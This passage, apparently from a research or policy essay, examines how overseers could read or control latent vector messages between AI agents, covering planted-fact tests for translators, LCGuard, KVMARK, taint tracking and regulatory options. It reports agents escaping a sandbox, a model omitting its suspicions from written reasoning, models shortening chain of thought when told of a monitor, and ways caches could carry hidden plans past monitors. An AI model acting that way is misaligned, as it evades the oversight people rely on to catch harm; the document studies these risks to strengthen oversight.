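A direct way to test a translator is to add a known fact to the sender's input and check whether it appears in the translation. Suppose the test team prepares 200 versions of the maintenance log. It adds the sentence "The night shift switched off the pressure alarm" to 100 of them and a harmless sentence of the same length to the other 100. The log reader reads each version and sends its latent message, which the translator describes without seeing the log. A grader who doesn't know which sentence was added then marks whether the description mentions the alarm being switched off.

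In an invented example, the translator's description mentions a fact for 80 of the 100 logs that contain it and for 5 of the 100 that don't, so the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Such facts are rare in practice. If one message in 1,000 contains one, then among 10,000 messages the translator will find 8 of the 10 real cases and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take about 3,700 logs that don't contain the fact, with no false alarms.

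The 20 misses need a closer look too, because the fact may never have entered the message. The team can find out by giving each message to the receiver and asking it to list safety problems. For the 100 logs with the planted fact, the results might be:

| | Receiver lists the alarm | Receiver does not |
|---|---|---|
| Translation mentions it | 75 | 5 |
| Translation does not mention it | 15 | 5 |

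The 15 cases in the bottom left matter most to an overseer, because the receiver got the information and the translator missed it.

Some variations make the test harder to pass by luck or by text inversion. The team can swap in a message from another log, as in the mismatched-message control, to see whether the translator mentions alarms whatever factory log the message came from. It can change "Tuesday" to "Monday" and check whether the translation changes to match. It can also have the log give only the purchase date and the length of the warranty, so that the sender has to work out that the warranty has expired. A translator that only recovers the log's wording would fail that version.

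Parts of this test already exist. Cheng and colleagues' invented registries come with known answers, and their LatentMAS receiver recovered the answers perfectly, so if a translator failed on the same caches, the fault would be in the translator. The published tests of the lens, the oracles and the NLAs used secrets planted in single models. Draft-KV's adapter also learned to let the receiver reproduce a text from the message alone. That shows what the receiver can recover, but it doesn't give an overseer an independent reading of the message.

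### Keeping text until a translator works

Pachocki wants to limit model capability until monitoring improves. Similarly, developers arguably shouldn't give up text messages until they have shown that a replacement works.

The evidence on translators mostly supports this. Translators that describe a language model's states in sentences invent details, and their main tests did not involve messages between agents. Having agents communicate in text also helps developers build better translators, because they can compare a translation of the sender's state with the message it wrote. If agents switched to vectors, developers would have to rely on planted facts, which cover only what the testers thought of.

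Critics can reply that text would fail the same standard. Readable messages did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and Opus 4.6 wrote nothing about its suspicions in several evaluations where the NLA found signs of them. These failures are a good reason to use translators alongside text now. A fair threshold for replacing text would be that a translator finds at least as many planted facts as a monitor that reads written messages, at the same false-alarm rate, even when the sender has learned to hide those facts.

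An accurate translation matters more when the message has no readable source. If two copies of a model share a cache of the maintenance log and the operator keeps the log, a poor translation slows people down, but they can still read the original. When an agent works out a plan in vectors and sends it that way, the translation may be the only account people can read before the receiver acts.

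## Safeguards and rules for latent channels

No translator can yet read latent messages reliably, so developers who want to use them need safeguards that work without a translation. The danger isn't limited to accidents, since researchers have shown that attackers can tamper with latent channels. The main options protect different things:

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
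| Text wherever a message crosses between organisations or leads to a consequential action | A readable statement where mistakes cost most | What the agents exchanged beforehand |
| A text copy beside each latent message | A searchable record, if the copy is accurate | The receiver may act on something the copy omits |
| A limit on message size | Bulk data, such as whole customer files | Short instructions |
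| Stored messages that investigators can replay | Evidence of what a message did | What the message means |
| Checks on actions | The systems and data that agents could damage | Intentions, and harm from permitted actions |

### Text at the boundaries

Suppose the factory's agents exchange caches with each other but send the warranty claim to the pump's manufacturer in writing. The manufacturer's agents receive nothing else, so people can read the whole message. Inside the factory, people can also read everything a payment approval is based on if an agent has to write a request before making the payment and whoever approves it acts only on that request.

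The text can still be wrong. If something in a cache leads the claims agent to write "Tuesday" incorrectly, the approver can read the date but cannot trace the error without the maintenance log. Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential. For example, few lists of dangerous actions would have included creating folders on a shared server, which is how OpenAI's agents began to organise in July 2026.

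### When the copy and the vectors disagree

A developer could instead attach a written copy to every latent message. Brito and Baquero (2026) tested a system like this in *When Latent Agents Lie*. Several specialist agents each read part of the evidence, wrote a short statement for a checking agent, and passed their full KV caches to a coordinator that gave the answer. Using Qwen3-4B, the coordinator answered 33.8% of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% when the agents communicated in text. The caches took up about 279 MB per question. The checking agent saw only the statements, so it could not notice when a cache differed from the statement sent with it. HyLaT's mixed messages have the same weakness.

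A copy can mislead people even if nobody intends it to. In the pump example, the sender gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.60 and "Monday" 0.30. Sampling put only one of them in the text, but the cache contains the log's evidence for both days, so the receiver may settle on Monday even if the text has "Tuesday".

To find out which part the receiver relies on, testers can remove each part in turn and then swap one for its counterpart from another log. With invented numbers and 100 runs per row, the results might be:

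| Text copy | Cache | Receiver writes "Tuesday" | Receiver writes "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | From the Tuesday log | 96 | 1 |
| Tuesday | None | 94 | 1 |
| None | From the Tuesday log | 93 | 2 |
| Tuesday | From a Monday log | 12 | 85 |

The receiver does equally well with the text alone and with the cache alone, so removing parts shows only that either is enough, not that the copy can be trusted. The swap in the last row shows that the receiver follows the cache when the two disagree. Testers should also pair a "Monday" text with the Tuesday cache, in case the receiver tends to answer "Monday" whatever the cache contains.

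When Brito and Baquero removed a specialist agent with essential evidence, 10 of 21 correct answers changed, so the coordinator did use what the specialists sent. But removing the whole agent doesn't separate the effect of its statement from the effect of its cache, so testers need to swap the two one at a time.

A copy can also agree with the cache but leave something out. To test for this, testers keep the text T fixed and vary the cache. If the copy is complete, then

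p(y | T, V) ≈ p(y | T, V′)

for any two caches V and V′ that fit the text, where y is what the receiver writes or does. At the factory, V could come from a log in which the night shift switched off the pressure alarm, and V′ from a log in which it didn't, with "The pump failed on Tuesday" beside both. If the receiver behaves differently, the copy has left out something that matters.

A text copy that passed this test would remove much of the reason for sending vectors, because the text would already contain everything the receiver uses. Speed would be the only remaining advantage, and writing the copy would reduce it. The sender could deliver the cache first and write the copy afterwards, but then nobody could read the copy in time to stop the receiver.

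Brito and Baquero also built a check that ties the statement to the cache. The software uses a secret key to compute a code from the statement, the sender's identity, the session, the model and a digital fingerprint of the cache. Any later change to the statement or the cache makes the code invalid. The check accepted all 774 genuine messages and rejected all 295 that the researchers had altered after sending. A valid code proves that the statement and the cache left the sender together, but they may still contradict each other.

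### Smaller messages and stored messages

A size limit works best against bulk leaks. *KVMARK* mentions a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of a cache's positions, which would reduce the 295 MB cache of a 2,000-token maintenance log to between 30 and 59 MB. The log takes up 4 kB as text, so the smaller cache could still convey all of it. Each message in Gazzaev and colleagues' experiments had only four vectors of 128 numbers. Assuming 16 bits per number, such a message could in principle hold as many bits as about 480 tokens of text, and an instruction to switch off an alarm needs fewer than ten tokens.

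Storing messages lets a company test new monitoring on past incidents. OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time depends on stored records. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox. A company that had deleted the messages could not have run this test in full.

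A cache is harder to replay than text because it works only with the right model and settings. *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) specifies what the software must store so that it can safely reuse a cache:

- which model produced it, and how the model and its tokenizer were set up
- the keys and values themselves, with their layers and token positions
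- its lineage, meaning whether a model computed it directly or the software copied, split or combined it from other caches
- where it is stored and which part of the system owns it

If the software cannot confirm that a cache is compatible, it returns to the text or recomputes the cache. *KV-LTM* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of personal assistants, also treats text as the reference. It checks each session's text against a stored fingerprint and can rebuild a missing or invalid cache from the verified text. If no good copy of the text survives, the assistant may not use the session as evidence.

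If all of this were stored, an investigator could rerun an incident with a mismatched message, or with none, to see what effect the original had. But the company would also have to keep every old version of its models, and a message made of "latent thoughts" has no source text to rebuild it from.

### LCGuard and private information

A shared cache can reveal what its sender has read to anyone who intercepts it. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, train a transformation that alters a cache before the sender passes it on. The training is a contest between two networks:

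1. A decoder tries to reconstruct the sender's private input from the altered cache. Its reconstruction loss, L_rec, falls as it improves.
2. The transformation then changes to make the decoder's job harder while keeping the cache useful for the task.

The transformation therefore aims to minimise

L_task − β · L_rec

where L_task measures errors on the task and β sets how much privacy counts. (The paper prints the reconstruction term with a plus sign, which contradicts its own description of the training.) One version protects each link separately. The full version assumes that the attacker can see every message in the system and combine them.

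The table shows results for four Qwen3-4B agents working in sequence on PrivacyLens, a benchmark about handling private information. Attack success is the rate at which an attacker recovers private inputs.

| Protection | Task accuracy | Helpfulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LatentMAS) | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.871 |
| Privacy rules for agents' behaviour (PrivAct) | 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.845 |
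| Random noise (ADAPT) | 0.420 | 0.285 | 0.332 |
| LCGuard, each link separately | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.259 |
| LCGuard, whole system | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.216 |

PrivAct barely reduced attack success, which suggests that controlling what agents write does little to limit what their caches reveal. Adding noise reduced attack success but made the agents much less useful. LCGuard did far better at both preventing attacks and keeping the agents useful. With Gemma-2-9B, it lowered attack success from 0.885 to 0.205, though a stronger decoder might recover more. Training it also requires knowing which inputs are private.

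LCGuard makes oversight harder because an investigator trying to use a stored cache to work out what the sender had read faces the same obstacle as the attacker. A company that uses LCGuard would therefore need to store the original text or the unaltered cache securely.

### KVMARK and altered caches

*KVMARK* presents a hidden mark that shows whether a cache comes from the expected agent. In each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in every attention head. The software changes each selected key or value by a small amount, for example

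Ṽ = V + α · σ

where α is the size of the change and σ is +1 or −1 in a pattern that only the holder of the key can reproduce. To check a cache, the software multiplies the selected numbers by the expected signs, averages over the heads and measures how closely the result matches the expected mark. A score above 0.01 counts as verified.

The mark reliably identifies where a cache came from. Across 1,500 handoffs between LatentMAS agents, the lowest score with the right key was 0.291 and the highest with a wrong key was 0.007. Accuracy on school maths was 92.0% without the mark and 92.4% with it. When the key also depended on the question, the check accepted only one of 500 old caches resubmitted for a new question. The check can also expose an agent that ignores its input and makes something up, because the marks of earlier agents are then missing. In one test where the second agent ignored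 its input, the first agent's mark appeared in only 3 of 500 cases, compared with all 500 in normal operation.

The paper also says that the mark detects caches altered on the way, with a detection rate of 100%. Its own figures don't support this:

| What happened to the cache | Average score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Rounding to 8 bits per number | 0.296 | 93.0% |
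| Moderate noise in the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Targeted change to keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Strong noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |

"Detection" here means that the mark was still present. All five scores are above 0.01, so the check would have verified caches that ruined the agents' answers. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because scores for unaltered caches vary by about 0.009 (one standard deviation) and 0.302 is well within their normal range. The scores for individual layers are more sensitive. In one test they flagged all 17 altered layers and none of the 19 others. But this required comparing clean and altered versions of 500 caches, and in practice the receiver has no clean version. The fingerprint that Brito and Baquero use is better suited to catching changes in transit, since any change invalidates it.

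Other safeguards can interfere with the mark. For example, removing positions to shrink a cache triggers false alarms. Marking a 14-token cache took 224 milliseconds and checking it took 154. Both times grow in proportion to length, so a 2,000-token log would take roughly 32 seconds to mark and 22 to check, although according to the paper, better code should be much faster.

Neither LCGuard nor KVMARK shows what a message means. A cache could come from the right agent and reveal no private data, yet still pass on a harmful plan. *KVMARK* acknowledges that its method cannot catch an agent that reads its input, adds a valid mark and deliberately produces misleading content.

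### Checking actions instead of messages

In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that safeguards need to provide a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on reading a model's language. A model computes with activations and uses words only for input and output, so what it writes may always misrepresent how it reached a result. He proposes taint tracking, in which software labels all data that a model has produced and follows the labels through the system. A policy set in advance lists what such data may never influence. At the factory, this policy could stop any value from the claims agent from changing the pressure alarm's settings, whether text or a cache led the agent to produce it.

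Taint tracking protects only what the policy lists. It would let through a false date on a warranty form, for example, because entering the date is a permitted action. It is also harder to infer an agent's intentions from its actions than from its reasoning. In its monitorability evaluations, OpenAI found that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and final outputs than when they read the chain of thought.

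Isolation and monitoring therefore complement each other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. The company has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. But it concludes from the Hugging Face attack that sandboxes alone are not enough. According to Business Today, its monitoring system begins with probes on a model's internal activity. Such probes could in principle screen latent messages too, if developers trained and tested them on those messages.

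### Whether a stored tensor is a log

The EU AI Act has articles on record-keeping and human oversight. Whether a company could meet such duties by storing tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a cache) depends on what the record is for.

If a log only has to show that an event took place, it hardly needs the tensor. It can record the time, the sender, the receiver and a fingerprint of the message. If someone has to reconstruct from the log how an error arose, the tensor could help, but only together with the model, its settings and the receiver's other input. The company may delete that model at the next update, which would leave the tensor largely unreadable.

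If a person must be able to understand the record, a tensor is not enough unless it comes with a reliable translator or the source text. Human oversight requires that understanding earlier, because a supervisor needs to know what is happening in time to stop a harmful action. Regulators could settle the record-keeping question for latent messages by requiring companies to keep the text the sender read and everything needed to replay the message. These records would also need protection, since LCGuard's tests show how much private information an unprotected cache reveals.

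Latent channels are most likely to appear first inside companies, so it also matters whether a rule covers internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles severe risks from models covered by the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law, the TFAIA. It applies to OpenAI's released models and "in some cases internally" to risks from circumventing oversight. A latent channel between internal agents could fall under that clause if OpenAI regarded it as a way around oversight, but an engineer who added it to save time might not see it that way.

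Readable records may also matter in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's commitments mostly concern the monitoring of single models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, the company promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* points out that the card doesn't explain how OpenAI would define that limit, so outsiders cannot tell when the company has reached it or whether a latent channel between agents would count. The promise matters because chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute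 now", as Tomek Korbak, one of OpenAI's alignment researchers, wrote.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of its research and says it also needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release, and OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A safety case for a group of agents would be a natural place to justify a latent channel. The developer would have to explain how overseers could detect a harmful plan sent through the channel, and show test results.

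Independent assessors can check some of this. OpenAI agreed to such assessments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

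### A ban, a disclosure duty or a performance standard

A ban on latent messages would be easiest to justify now, before companies build products around them. It would keep careful developers from losing customers to less careful ones, and inspectors could check source code for violations without interpreting vectors. Current tools for translating the messages are also too unreliable to make them safe to use.

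The main problem with a ban on latent communication is deciding what it should cover. It could include harmless cases, such as two copies of a model sharing the cache of a log that remains on file. It could also be easy to evade, since a company could merge two agents into one system and argue that no message passes between them. That would turn latent communication into latent reasoning, which is no more readable. Researchers also need latent messages to develop translators for them.

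A narrower ban would avoid some of this by covering only messages that cross between organisations or lead directly to consequential actions. A regulator could also limit how much computation happens between written messages. Pachocki described Astra's depth relative to GPT-4's, and the same measure could be applied to a whole chain of agents by adding up the layer steps since the last piece of text. Such a limit would restrict long unwritten reasoning, but not the transfer of a cache from layer to matching layer, which adds no depth and can still carry private facts or instructions.

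A much less demanding rule would require companies to disclose whether their agents exchange latent messages, between which models, for what tasks, and what text they keep. This would cost companies little and give outsiders information they now have to get from leaks. The rule could build on the monitorability tests that OpenAI published partly so that other developers could report results for their own models. But disclosure wouldn't stop anyone from using an unsafe channel, and a vague report would be as little use as Astra's undefined limit. Regulators would have to specify the tests, including the swap of text and cache, and let assessors check companies' reports against the code.

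Under a performance standard, developers could use any channel as long as overseers can detect enough of what passes through it. The rule would treat text and vectors alike, so a company could not pass by producing written messages that nobody can follow. It would also reward work on better translators. The standard fits reasonably well with what OpenAI says it wants from lawmakers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules could set a higher detection standard for more capable models.

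But the test behind such a standard may be unreliable, because developers can train for a known test and models may behave differently when they recognise one. According to Astra's system card, merely telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping the planted facts secret and changing them often. No translator has yet passed such a test on messages between language-model agents, so for now a strict standard would have much the same effect as a ban, except that a developer could end it by showing that a translator works.
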